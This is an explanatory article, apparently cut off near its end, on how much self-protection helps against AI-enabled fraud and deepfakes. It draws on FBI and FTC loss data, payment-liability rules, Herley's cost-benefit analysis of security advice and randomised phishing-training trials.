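# How far people can protect themselves against AI-enabled fraud and deepfakes

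## What self-protection means and how large the losses are

In AI-enabled fraud, criminals use artificial intelligence to produce the deception, such as the wording of a message, the sound of a voice or the face on a video call. Most of the schemes are older than the technology; criminals have long posed as relatives, bank staff and investment advisers. Voice clones and deepfakes are newer. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did.

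The usual public response to fraud is to advise people on how to avoid it. AARP's *New FBI Report*, a news article from the American organisation for people over 50, is a typical example. It tells readers to verify unsolicited contacts independently, never send money under pressure, use two-factor authentication and avoid suspicious links. These are all forms of self-protection, which means anything a potential victim does to avoid fraud. How much harm self-protection prevents depends on the kind of scam, the kind of precaution and who pays when the precaution fails.

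Criminals use text generation and voice cloning for different tasks. A text generator writes fluent prose on request and can carry on a conversation. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), criminals use such programs to write emails in the style of a company's chief executive and to produce thousands of investment chats that look different to each target, which would take longer by hand. A voice-cloning program uses a recording of someone speaking to produce new speech in that voice. Callers use it to imitate a relative in distress or a manager who wants a wire transfer.

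### One scam, from contact to recovery

A scammer contacts a victim, engages them with a story and asks for a payment under a false pretext. Bagdoyan (2026) gave this outline to Congress in *Consumer Protection*, on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies. If the victim notices in time, an attempt to recover the money follows.

The FBI describes a case from August 2025 that went through all of these stages. The victims were completing a home purchase when they received an email impersonating their attorneys, and they wired more than $449,000. After discovering the fraud, they told their bank, and their attorneys tried and failed to reach the receiving bank. A complaint then went to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's reporting office, whose recovery team asked the receiving bank to freeze the account, which still held the full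 sum. The FBI does not say whether AI was used to write the email, but the buyers' options would have been much the same either way.

The buyers had few of those options at the point of contact. They could check the sender's address, but only an email provider could have stopped the message from arriving. Similarly, only the platform or the telephone company can stop a scam advertisement or call from reaching people. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, includes a trial in which banks shared intelligence with a major platform and the detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30 per cent. UK Finance also calculates that 66 per cent of the cases in which British victims send the money themselves begin online, and another 17 per cent through telecoms. It wants those industries to bear more of the cost, and its percentages don't measure how much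 of the fraud a platform could have caught.

During the persuasion stage, the buyers' one strong defense was to call their attorneys on a number from earlier paperwork and ask whether the instructions were real. The request was less likely to seem suspicious because people buying a house expect to be asked for a very large transfer. Outsiders can sometimes spot a scam that the victim cannot, and British mobile networks now send banks real-time signals when a scam may be under way.

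A low transfer limit might have helped at the payment stage, but buyers would have had to raise it to make the purchase. The bank had more options. Banks can check that the name on the instruction matches the name on the receiving account, show a warning, or delay the payment. The GAO's *Payment Scams* (2024) reports that some American institutions and payment apps slow payments down to give customers time to verify them. In Britain, branch staff learn to recognise customers who may be acting under a criminal's instructions and to call the police. UK Finance reports that this scheme prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025.

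Recovering stolen money depends on speed and on how the victim paid. In 2025 the FBI's team froze $679 million, or 58 per cent, of the $1.16 billion at stake in the incidents it took up. But it took up only 3,900 incidents, probably among the more promising ones, while IC3 received 452,868 complaints of fraud committed by internet or other technology. Money sent through a payment app is hard to get back, as Bagdoyan notes, and a scammer who has a gift card's number and PIN can access its value directly.

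A call to the attorneys would have exposed this fraud because the buyers knew whom they meant to pay. The same check does not work against investment scams. In the pattern the FBI describes, scammers make contact by text, advertisement or dating app, move the conversation to a messaging platform and introduce the target to a group of supposed insiders. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading site, sees invented profits there and invests more. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand taxes and fees. When FBI agents contacted 3,780 people in the middle of such schemes in 2025, 78 per cent did not know they were being scammed.

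UK Finance distinguishes "malicious redirection", in which the payer means to pay someone legitimate but the money goes elsewhere, from "malicious payee" fraud, in which the money reaches the intended recipient, who is a fraudster. Checking the payee's name does little to prevent malicious payee fraud, and customers who trust the recipient tend to click past warnings. Victims could still look the firm up in a regulator's register, but they would have to doubt it first. In Britain, redirection's share of losses from payments that victims authorised fell from more than half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to malicious payees rose by 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million. A simple call-back works best against redirection, so the fraud it handles best is a shrinking part of the problem, at least in Britain.

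### Detection, verification and standing precautions

People can protect themselves through detection, verification and standing precautions, and evidence about one does not carry over to another. Detection means judging from a message, voice or video itself whether it is fake. Verification means confirming a request through a route that the fraudster does not control, whatever the message looks or sounds like. Standing precautions are arrangements that a person makes before any scam begins, such as a payment limit, two-factor authentication or a savings account that releases money only after some days.

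Better fakes directly weaken detection, but they weaken verification much less. A parent who calls a daughter's known number can expose a perfect clone of her voice as easily as a poor one. However, a good fake can remove the doubt that would have prompted the parent to call.

Standing precautions don't depend on anyone's judgement in the moment. But the account holder can usually undo them, and a scammer who has won that person's trust can ask them to. One-time passcodes, the short codes that banks text to customers as a second proof of identity, have the same weakness. UK Finance reports that criminals now routinely talk cardholders into handing them over. Even so, the passcodes and related checks have helped to reduce the average loss per case, so a precaution that criminals can get round may still limit losses.

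### Catching more fakes by trusting less

Detection tests can mislead, because people may catch more fakes either by getting better at telling fake from genuine or by becoming more suspicious of everything. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two apart "sensitivity" and a general tendency to favour one answer "response bias".

Suppose that a reader sorts twenty messages, ten fake and ten genuine. The numbers here are invented.

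| Reader | Fakes rejected, of 10 | Genuine messages rejected, of 10 | Correct answers, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| After a frightening warning | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| After training that sharpens judgement | 8 | 2 | 16 |

The warned reader catches three more fakes than before but also mistakes three more genuine messages for fakes, so the number of correct answers stays the same. Counting only the fakes caught would therefore make the warning look as successful as the training.

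The standard measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), shows the same result. It is the difference between the two rejection rates after each is converted into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve: d′ = z(share of fakes rejected) − z(share of genuine messages rejected). d′ is 0.84 both before the warning, z(0.5) − z(0.2), and after it, z(0.8) − z(0.5), but rises to 1.68 for the trained reader.

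Outside a laboratory, genuine messages greatly outnumber fakes, so extra suspicion falls mostly on genuine messages. In an inbox of 990 genuine messages and 10 fakes, the same warning would lead the reader to catch three more fakes and reject 297 more genuine messages. This can still be worthwhile when a check takes a minute and a mistake costs the deposit on a house, but it rarely is for everyday email. A trial that leaves out genuine messages cannot show whether people got better at spotting fakes or just became more suspicious of every message.

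### Who made the payment

When self-protection fails, who bears the loss usually depends on who made the payment. In unauthorised payment fraud, someone else moves the victim's money without permission, while in authorised payment fraud, the victim is deceived into sending it. British banks call most fraud of the second kind authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

In the United States, a hoax caller's victim has more legal protection if the caller makes the transfer than if the victim does. Suppose the caller claims to work for the customer's bank. If the customer reads out a texted code and the caller uses it to move the money, the transfer counts as unauthorised under federal rules known as Regulation E. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* add that carelessness cannot increase the customer's liability beyond the limits in the rules, though slow reporting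 can leave the customer with part of the loss. If the caller instead persuades the customer to make the transfer, Regulation E gives no protection, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Cold Reality of Authorized Push Payment Fraud* (2024). The GAO explains that this is because a person with authority over the account approved the payment. American victims of such scams sometimes get money back, but Rust (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, evidence to Congress for the Consumer Federation of America, stresses that they depend on the provider's goodwill.

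Britain obliges banks to refund many authorised losses too, and the gap persists there in a smaller form. Neopay, a payments consultancy, summarises the 2025 position from UK Finance's data: banks refunded almost all unauthorised losses and 61 per cent of authorised ones. The sums per case also differ widely. UK Finance counted £703.4 million of unauthorised losses across 3.81 million cases, about £184 each, and £576.4 million of authorised losses across 248,070 cases, about £2,320 each. (A case is a card or account, so one person may appear more than once.)

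Fraudsters use cloned voices and machine-written messages to persuade people to act. Some victims will give up a code and keep their right to a refund. Others will send the money themselves, a category of fraud with larger losses and weaker protection.

### What the official totals count

The FBI's IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than the year before. Fraud accounted for about 85 per cent of the losses. The rest came from other internet crime, such as data breaches and ransomware, so the full total overstates reported losses to scams.

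The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, counted $15.9 billion in losses for 2025 from 3 million fraud reports. The figure comes from its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Adding it to the FBI's figure would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from IC3. The size of the overlap is unknown.

Both totals are well below the true losses because most victims do not report to any official body. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, the private American organisation that handles consumer complaints. Bagdoyan cites a 2015 Justice Department estimate that 15 per cent of fraud victims report to law enforcement. Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC has estimated that consumer fraud cost up to $195.9 billion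 in 2024, about sixteen times the reported losses, though this is the top of a very uncertain range. FTC officials told the GAO that they would need more research to extrapolate a single figure for scams from complaints. The US government has no common estimate, or even a common definition of a scam.

For 2025, the FBI also counted complaints related to AI for the first time. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all losses. The FBI counts a complaint if its information "contains a reference to" AI, so the victim must have recognised the fraud, reported it to IC3 and mentioned AI. A parent who learns that a caller was not their son has reason to suspect a voice clone, but someone who spent months chatting with an investment adviser may not know whether a person or a program wrote the messages. Complaints that mentioned AI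 accounted for $632 million of the more than $8 billion in reported investment fraud losses, and the FBI itself concludes from this that victims may not know when AI was used.

The label's wording also seems to allow complaints about a fake "AI trading" product that involved no AI, or complaints from victims who wrongly guessed that AI was involved. So the $893 million leaves out some AI-related fraud and may include some fraud that didn't involve AI.

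Neither the AI count nor the overall totals show how much AI has added to the losses. Measuring that would require an estimate of what the same criminals would have stolen without AI. People were sending false wire instructions to home buyers before chatbots existed, so an AI-written email does not mean that AI caused the whole $449,000 loss. The FBI has no earlier AI count for comparison, and the 26 per cent rise in its total combines any effect of AI with other changes, including how many victims came forward.

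UK Finance recorded £55.5 million of losses to people posing as bank staff or police in 2025, the lowest since 2020, and £5.6 million to people posing as chief executives, the lowest since 2021. Voice cloning ought to help most with impersonation, so these figures are a reason not to assume that more convincing imitation leads directly to larger losses. They do not show that cloned voices are harmless, because banks were improving their checks over the same years.

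## Cormac Herley's argument that ignoring security advice is rational

Following advice like AARP's takes time. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2009) argued that this time is usually worth more than the losses the advice prevents. He was writing about passwords, fake websites and browser warnings, well before voice clones became a concern, but his reasoning applies to any precaution that many people must take to protect a few.

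Herley suggested that users who ignored security advice were making a sensible trade. Experts at the time usually said that users were lazy, or that the tools were too awkward and users needed better teaching. Herley argued that only a small fraction of users fall victim to a given attack in any year, but everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it, often every day. The advice can prevent at most the harm the attack already does. If the total effort of following it outweighs that harm, people would be better off putting up with the attacks.

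Herley described this effort as an externality, the economist's term for a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. His simplest example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million messages and made $2,731 in sales. If one message in a hundred reached an inbox and took two seconds to deal with, the recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000 at twice the minimum wage. The spammer lost none of that time and had no reason to care about it. Similarly, people who write security advice don't lose the time that others spend following it, so they have little reason to keep it short.

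### The test and the phishing sum

Herley's test for a piece of advice is:

ΔCost < Δp · H

ΔCost is the average extra cost per user of following the advice for a year. p is the share of users who fall victim to an attack in a year, and Δp is how much the advice reduces that share. H is the harm to each victim, including lost money and time spent sorting things out. The right-hand side is therefore the average harm that the advice prevents per user. Herley complained that experts recommended anything that made Δp greater than zero and treated the user's time as free.

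Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain a click, a password or a payment, shows how demanding the test is. Herley used an estimate that 0.37 per cent of users fell for it each year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours recovering. Advice that halved the risk would have a Δp of 0.00185 and would save the average user 0.0185 hours, or 67 seconds, a year. Following the advice would therefore be worthwhile only if it took less than a fifth of a second a day.

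The usual advice was to inspect web addresses, but what users were told to look for kept changing. Early phishing pages often had numeric addresses, so experts told people to distrust those. Phishers then moved on to misspelt company names, and later to addresses that contained the correct name in the wrong place. Users eventually needed to know which part of an address identifies its owner, and even then some genuine banks used addresses that didn't contain the bank's name. If checking addresses took a minute a day, it would take each user 365 minutes a year, to avoid an average of 2.22 minutes of clearing up after phishing.

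Herley also compared the costs in dollars. He and a colleague had estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million online adults. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents pays for about 2.6 minutes by Herley's rounding. Advice that took each person longer than that per year would cost more than phishing did, even if it prevented every loss. If all 180 million people spent a minute a day following advice, their time would cost $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage.

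Herley's $60 million estimate of phishing losses was well below most others at the time. But his conclusion about a minute a day would hold even if the true losses were a hundred times higher, because the cost of that time was about 265 times his estimate.

### The same sum with 2025 losses

The FTC's total of reported fraud losses for 2025 is $15.9 billion, which happens to equal Herley's figure for the cost of a minute a day. The Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026) gives 269.8 million adults in July 2025, so the average reported loss was $58.94 per adult. The table shows how much time a year an adult could spend on advice before it cost more than it saved. It uses two hourly rates, Herley's $7.25 and the $38.00 that private-sector employees earned on average in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

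| Share of losses the advice prevents | Saving per adult per year | Break-even time at $7.25 an hour | Break-even time at $38.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $58.94 | 8 hours 8 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| A tenth | $5.89 | 49 minutes | 9 minutes |
| A hundredth | $0.59 | 5 minutes | 56 seconds |

The new average is about 177 times Herley's 33 cents, but fraud may have grown far less than that. His figure covered only phishing, while the new one covers all reported fraud, including investment scams, romance scams and fake online shops. No single piece of advice addresses all of these, so the first row is a limit on the total effort worth making against every kind of fraud. Reported losses to imposter scams, where voice cloning should help criminals most, were a little over $3.5 billion, which is about $13 per adult, or 20 minutes a year at average earnings.

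Spending a minute a day on security advice would cost each adult $231 a year at average earnings, almost four times the average reported fraud loss per adult. At $7.25 an hour, it would cost $44, and the advice would have to prevent three quarters of all reported fraud losses to be worth it.

Counting unreported fraud changes the result considerably. The FTC's highest estimate for 2024 is $195.9 billion, or about $726 per adult. At average earnings, advice that prevented a tenth of that loss would be worth nearly two hours of a person's time a year. Advice that took a minute a day would be worth following if it prevented about a third, though preventing that much fraud would be remarkable.

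The table also leaves out the time that victims lose. The Federal Reserve (2025) found in its annual household survey that 8 per cent of American adults experienced fraud unrelated to a credit card in 2024. If each of them spent the ten hours that Herley assumed for a phishing victim, that would add an average of 48 minutes a year across all adults. But Herley's sums also leave out the time and opportunities that people lose when they follow advice to be suspicious and reject genuine messages.

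Given present-day losses, Herley's case against constant daily vigilance still looks strong, but the case against spending a few minutes a year guarding against fraud is much weaker than it was for phishing in 2009.

### The premise that banks absorb the losses

Herley's second reason for ignoring advice was that banks would refund the victim anyway. His phishing calculation doesn't rely on this, because he assumed that users bore the whole $60 million and found that the advice still wasn't worth following. If the bank pays, the customer doesn't lose even the 33 cents.

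He had good grounds for this in 2009. Wells Fargo guaranteed to cover all money taken online by someone the customer hadn't authorised, and Fidelity promised to reimburse losses from unauthorised activity. Regulation E backed these promises. As Herley describes it, the regulation covered transfers other than those by cheque or credit card, and limited even a careless customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days of discovering it.

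It helps to add a term to Herley's test. Let s be the share of the harm that falls on the victim. A customer who thinks only of their own interests should follow advice when:

ΔCost < s · Δp · H

If s is close to zero, almost no precaution is worth the customer's effort, even one that would save the bank a great deal. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. This problem depends on who pays for the fraud. Better advice would fix a different problem, which is advice that does society more harm than the fraud itself.

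The premise fails for many payments victims make themselves. Like Regulation E, both guarantees covered only transfers the customer had not authorised. For someone who wires money to a cloned voice, s may be close to 1. Such payments account for much of the total losses. The FTC says consumers reported losing more through bank payments in 2025 than through any other method, with cryptocurrency second, although they mentioned credit cards most often.

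Consumers don't usually have to cover credit card fraud. The Federal Reserve's survey estimated that other fraud took $84 billion in 2024, of which victims recovered $21 billion, according to Reg Report's *Inflation, prices remain a top concern in U.S. households, Fed says* (2025). Victims bore the remaining $63 billion, which puts s at roughly 0.75 overall. The $84 billion includes both authorised and unauthorised payments, so s must be higher for some victims and lower for others. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve noted that the financial products involved often come with no automatic protection or guarantee of recovery, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve Steps Up Fight Against Consumer Fraud*.

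The $63 billion works out at $234 per adult, almost exactly the cost of a minute a day at average earnings. On this figure, a minute of vigilance a day would break even only if it prevented practically all the losses.

### Ruinous losses and uneven risks

Herley thought that experts exaggerated the value of security advice by describing the worst case. The harm to a victim equals the average harm per user divided by the share of users who become victims, which for phishing made it about 270 times the average. He argued that since most people who ignored the warnings came to no harm, they were right to base their decision on the average.

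But people insure their houses, although the premiums exceed the average loss from fire, because one large loss hurts more than many small ones. Fraud losses are also concentrated in a few large cases. In *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025*, the FTC (2025) reports a median loss of $900 among victims aged 60 and over in 2024. Losses above $100,000 made up 5 per cent of their loss reports but 68 per cent of the money lost. In scams that begin with a fake security alert, the victim moves money to "protect" it, and the FTC (2026) says that the loss is often limited only by how much money the victim has available.

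A standard piece of economics gives a sense of how much this matters. Take someone with $120,000 in savings and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $100,000 of it to a scam. The average loss is $100 a year. If the value they place on their savings rises with the logarithm of the amount, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last, the most they should pay to remove the risk is:

$120,000 × (1 − (20,000 / 120,000)^0.001) ≈ $215

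If the scam left them with only $1,200, the average loss would be $119, but they should pay about $551. Judging by these invented numbers, allowing for ruin multiplies the effort worth making by perhaps two to five. That could justify a precaution that narrowly failed Herley's test, but it would not have justified spending a minute a day reading web addresses in 2009.

Averages across the whole population also hide differences in risk. After adjusting for the size of each age group, the FTC found that Americans aged 60 and over were nearly twice as likely as younger adults to report a six-figure loss, and five times as likely to report losing money to a tech support scam, but less likely to report losing money to fraud overall. Someone designing advice for older people would therefore need to know which scam it was meant to prevent. According to Reg Report, the survey found that people encountered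 fraud at similar rates across income groups.

In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) calculated how uneven risk affects the value of two-factor authentication (2FA). They imagined introducing it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They assumed that a quarter of the workers had weak passwords and a 20 per cent chance of being hacked each year, that the rest had a 1 per cent chance, and that 2FA halved the risk. Requiring everyone to use it produced a net loss of $126 a week per 1,000 workers, because most of them spent time on codes they didn't need. Limiting it to those who stood to benefit produced a net gain of $96.

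The researchers chose the risks more or less arbitrarily, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative. The break-even points are more informative. For a worker who kept $741 in the account and logged in once a week, 2FA paid off if the annual risk of a hack was above 1.5 per cent. With daily logins, the threshold rose to 4.9 per cent. For a worker who logged in daily but kept very little in the account, it was 68 per cent.

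Because some people face more risk than others, Herley favored aiming advice at those who needed it. He praised a scheme in which security groups replaced phishing pages with a short lesson, so only people who had clicked on a phishing link spent time on it.

### Whether people actually weigh the costs

Herley inferred from people's behaviour that they had judged that following security advice took too much effort. But people may also ignore advice because they have never heard it, or because they wrongly believe that they won't be victims. Most of the people the FBI contacted in the middle of investment scams had not realised they were being scammed. They might have valued protection very highly and still seen no reason to use it.

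Redmiles and colleagues tested whether people weigh costs and risks sensibly in an experiment where the researchers knew both. They recruited 150 American workers on Mechanical Turk to use a simulated bank account for five days. Some participants began with $1 and earned another dollar for each daily login, up to $5. Others began with $5 and lost it if they failed to log in. The site showed each participant the chance of a hack, which was 1, 20 or 50 per cent, and how much of that risk 2FA would remove, which was 50 or 90 per cent. Participants then decided whether to use 2FA. A program "hacked" accounts at random and emptied them, and participants kept whatever money they had left.

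The researchers counted using 2FA as rational only when it was worth more than the time it took, valued at an estimated wage of $4.97 an hour. With a 20 per cent risk and 50 per cent protection, 2FA was worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $5, or 50 cents, which is about six minutes of a worker's time. With a 1 per cent risk and the same protection, it was worth 2.5 cents, or 18 seconds.

Participants made the rational choice 48 per cent of the time in the first round and 58 per cent in a second round soon afterwards. Choosing at random between the two options would give 50 per cent. Participants did better when the risk was higher. In the highest-risk settings, they chose rationally 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 75 per cent in the second, compared with 33 and 46 per cent in the lowest-risk settings.

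In those lowest-risk settings 2FA was never worth the time, so the figure of 33 per cent would mean that two thirds of participants turned it on anyway, the opposite of the neglect Herley described. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' other finding that people were more likely to turn on 2FA when the stated risk was higher, so it would be unwise to conclude much from it.

Habit influenced participants' choices more than calculation did. What they had done in the first round accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in their second-round choices, and the researchers attribute about another 15 per cent to what participants had learned about the time involved. The stated risks and the type of account accounted for 9 to 15 per cent. People who already had the $5 were more likely to protect it than people who had to earn it. Having a strong password or good intentions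 about security made no difference to whether someone used 2FA.

Participants therefore responded to risks and costs, but not reliably enough to support the claim that the public has weighed the costs and benefits of security advice and rejected it. They were also less indifferent to security than the paper's title suggests with its joke that users always choose dancing pigs over security. Only 125 people finished the first round and 107 the second, and they were younger and better educated than Americans in general. They also had an advantage over fraud victims because the site told them the odds, whereas a caller with a cloned voice tries to make the risk look like zero.

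### The compliance budget

People may have good reason to neglect a piece of advice even if it passes Herley's test on its own. In a 2008 study of why staff bypass security rules, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham introduced the "compliance budget". As Herley explains it, people and organisations have a limited capacity to follow instructions, and once they have used it up, they can take on a new precaution only by dropping another. The benefit of the new precaution is then reduced by whatever protection the old one gave.

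Herley noted that a US government list of security tips had 51 items, each leading to at least a page of text. Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek (2016), in *How I Learned to be Secure*, reported that the quantity of advice was still overwhelming and that users picked up their skills from it haphazardly. Redmiles (2019), in *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*, found that educational materials recommended hundreds of behaviours and that experts were unable or unwilling to say which mattered most. She thought this was hardest on users with the fewest resources.

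Advice about fraud has also multiplied. The FTC's campaign for older adults, Pass It On, covers 13 common frauds, from fake charities to romance scams, and the agency distributed nearly 1.7 million items in fiscal year 2025. Its factsheets are brief, and most people will need only one or two of them. But someone who tried to memorize the warning signs for all 13 would use up limited time and effort on scams they may never encounter.

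Herley thought that experts should withdraw advice once it stopped being useful, but that nobody had much incentive to do so. The person who removes a tip takes the blame if something goes wrong and gains nothing otherwise. The advice to look for bad spelling is a good candidate for removal now that text generators write fluent prose. It takes up people's attention and may lead them to trust a well-written message.

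### Advice that could pass the test

In a note to his paper, Herley asked readers not to take it as encouragement to ignore security advice. He accepted that most of the advice had some benefit and expected people to adopt precautions that offered more benefit for the time they took. A person can rationally ignore a list of 51 tips as a whole even if one of them is worth following.

Precautions that people set up once can avoid the largest costs Herley identified, which came from repeating a small task every day. If putting a limit on transfers takes ten minutes and the limit stays in place for five years, the time costs $6.33 at average earnings, or about $1.27 a year. The limit would pay for itself if it prevented little more than 2 per cent of the average adult's reported losses. The cost is higher for people who often need to raise the limit, just as 2FA takes some time at every login.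 Since people in the experiment by Redmiles and colleagues tended to stay with their first choice, the best time to offer these precautions may be when people open an account.

Checks can also take little time if people save them for rare, large payments. The home buyers who wired $449,000 because of a false email could have spent ten minutes telephoning their attorneys. If their time is valued at average earnings, that call would be worth making if there were more than a one-in-71,000 chance that it would reveal false instructions. Herley's objection to inspecting every web address does not apply here. A rule based on the size of the payment also doesn't depend on people noticing that something is wrong, which they often fail to do.

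These calculations all assume a value for Δp, the reduction in risk, which nobody knows for most advice. Herley looked for evidence that users who followed advice fared better than those who ignored it, and found very little. *Measuring Security Practices*, a later article in *Communications of the ACM*, likewise describes the practical effect of recommended practices on risk as not well established. Comparing people who take precautions with people who don't can mislead, since careful people may differ in other ways. A more reliable way to estimate Δp is to give the advice to a randomly chosen group and compare the share who fall for a fraud with the share among everyone else.

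## The phishing training trial at UC San Diego Health

In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider in California, ran a trial of the training that employers give staff to stop them clicking on phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports the results for 19,789 full-time employees. Showing employees a lesson after they clicked lowered the share who clicked on a typical email by less than two percentage points.

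### How the trial worked

UC San Diego Health already used two kinds of training. Every employee had to take an online security course once a year, with videos and quizzes from the training company KnowBe4. The employer also sent staff simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicked the link landed on a page about phishing. Security professionals call this "embedded training" because employees get the lesson during their ordinary work.

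The employer randomly assigned each person to one of five groups of about 3,950. Four groups saw a lesson after clicking. Two of the lessons were static pages of tips, and two were interactive exercises with questions about a sample email. In each format, one version gave generic advice and the other analyzed the email the employee had just fallen for. The fifth group, the control, saw only a "404" error page.

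Employees received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. A separate random draw decided which of ten emails they received and in what order. Some emails were far more tempting than others: 1.82 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.80 per cent clicked on one about the vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in August would see clicks fall by 94 per cent even if nobody had learned anything. Comparing trained and untrained people on the same emails prevents such a fall from being mistaken for an effect of training.

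### What the training changed

The annual course had no untrained control group, because everyone had to take it. The researchers instead compared employees by how recently they had taken it, and found no significant difference in how often they clicked. Those who had last taken the course more than a year earlier clicked about as often as those who had finished it within the past month. This comparison would miss a benefit that lasted for years. But earlier studies had found that what people learn from such training fades within months, so if the course worked, those who had just taken it should have clicked less.

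The researchers could directly compare the four groups that received embedded training with the control group. The table covers six of the ten emails and shows the share of people who clicked on each, with a simple average for the trained groups.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
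| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

The averages, 13.8 and 12.0 per cent, differ by 1.7 percentage points before rounding. UC San Diego's announcement, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes this as a 2 per cent reduction in the likelihood of clicking, which understates the effect, because the likelihood fell by about an eighth.

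The researchers also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the email, the month and each person's earlier clicks. In this model, trained staff had 9.5 per cent lower odds of clicking (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking), with a margin of error from 5 to 14 per cent. At the control group's average, that would be a fall of about 1.1 percentage points, so 1.7 may be slightly too high. The effect is probably real, but it is small compared with the differences between emails. Training made almost no difference on the vacation email, the most tempting of the ten.

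The share of staff who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7 per cent in the first month to 56 per cent by the eighth. About a quarter clicked at least twice, but only 3.5 per cent clicked four times or more, so singling out a few careless people could not have solved the problem.

Some of the improvement may also have come from staff becoming more suspicious of emails in general rather than better at recognising phishing. The researchers had no data on how staff treated genuine emails, so they could not tell whether trained employees had also begun to ignore messages they needed.

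### Why the lessons did so little

Embedded training teaches only the people who click on a simulated phishing email. In a typical simulation, about 10 per cent of staff clicked, and the other 90 per cent learned nothing from it. Employees who avoided one email could still fall for the next, and hundreds avoided seven simulated emails and then clicked on the eighth.

This also dilutes the average effect. By the second month, only about a tenth of the people in the trained groups had seen a lesson, but the analysis compared everyone in those groups with the control group. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of running the programme, and the effect on someone who read a lesson could be larger.

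Few employees read the training pages. They closed the page immediately in 37 to 51 per cent of sessions, depending on the version of the training, though browser settings that block the page's timer may explain some of these. More than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds and more than three quarters within a minute. Employees reached the end and pressed the completion button in about 24 per cent of sessions. They were just as likely to finish a repeat lesson as their first, so weariness with repeated training does not seem to be the cause. The researchers think that people at work treat security as secondary to their tasks. Earlier laboratory studies had found much larger benefits from training, but volunteers in one of them spent 15 minutes on the training.

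Employees may have been sensible to close the page, by Herley's reasoning. His figures imply that training that cut the risk from phishing by an eighth would save the average person about 17 seconds a year. Employees have even less reason to read the page if their employer bears most of the harm from a successful attack.

### The better results among people who finished

Employees who had completed at least one interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on later emails than those who saw interactive lessons but never finished one. The lessons may not have caused this difference, because employees chose whether to finish, and someone who patiently answers every question about a fake email may also read real emails more carefully. It is therefore unclear whether training would work if employers could get people to complete it.

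Ho and colleagues argue that this kind of self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If careful people finished whatever lesson they saw, those who finished a static page should also have clicked less, but they didn't. However, finishing a static page required only scrolling to the end and pressing a button, while the interactive lessons required an answer to every question. Employees completed 33 per cent of the generic static sessions but only 16 per cent of the generic interactive ones, so the people who finished an interactive lesson may have been a more unusual group.

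Comparing the randomly assigned groups doesn't show whether finishing an interactive lesson makes people less likely to click. Averaged over the ten emails, 12.1 per cent of people in the static groups clicked, compared with 12.0 per cent in the interactive groups. But if only a fifth of people finished an interactive lesson, and each became 19 per cent less likely to click, the average for the whole group would fall by less than half a percentage point. The trial could easily have failed to detect a drop that small. A better test would require a randomly chosen group of employees to finish the lesson.

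More worryingly, among people who received static lessons, each additional lesson completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of clicking again. Self-selection may also explain this result, because only people who keep clicking can complete several lessons. The researchers adjusted for earlier clicks, but these people may differ in other ways.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations using records from 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one simulated phishing email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who had not clicked. The researchers attributed most of this gap to lasting differences between people, possibly including their technical skill or the pressure of their jobs. They estimated that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking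 again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the researchers could not compare them with people who clicked and saw none.

### Other trials with untrained groups

A longer Swiss study had already cast doubt on embedded training. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. Half the employees were assigned to see a training page if they fell for one. This group clicked on about 6.1 per cent of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with about 5.2 per cent (3,087 clicks) in the group without training. The training group also more often went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password.

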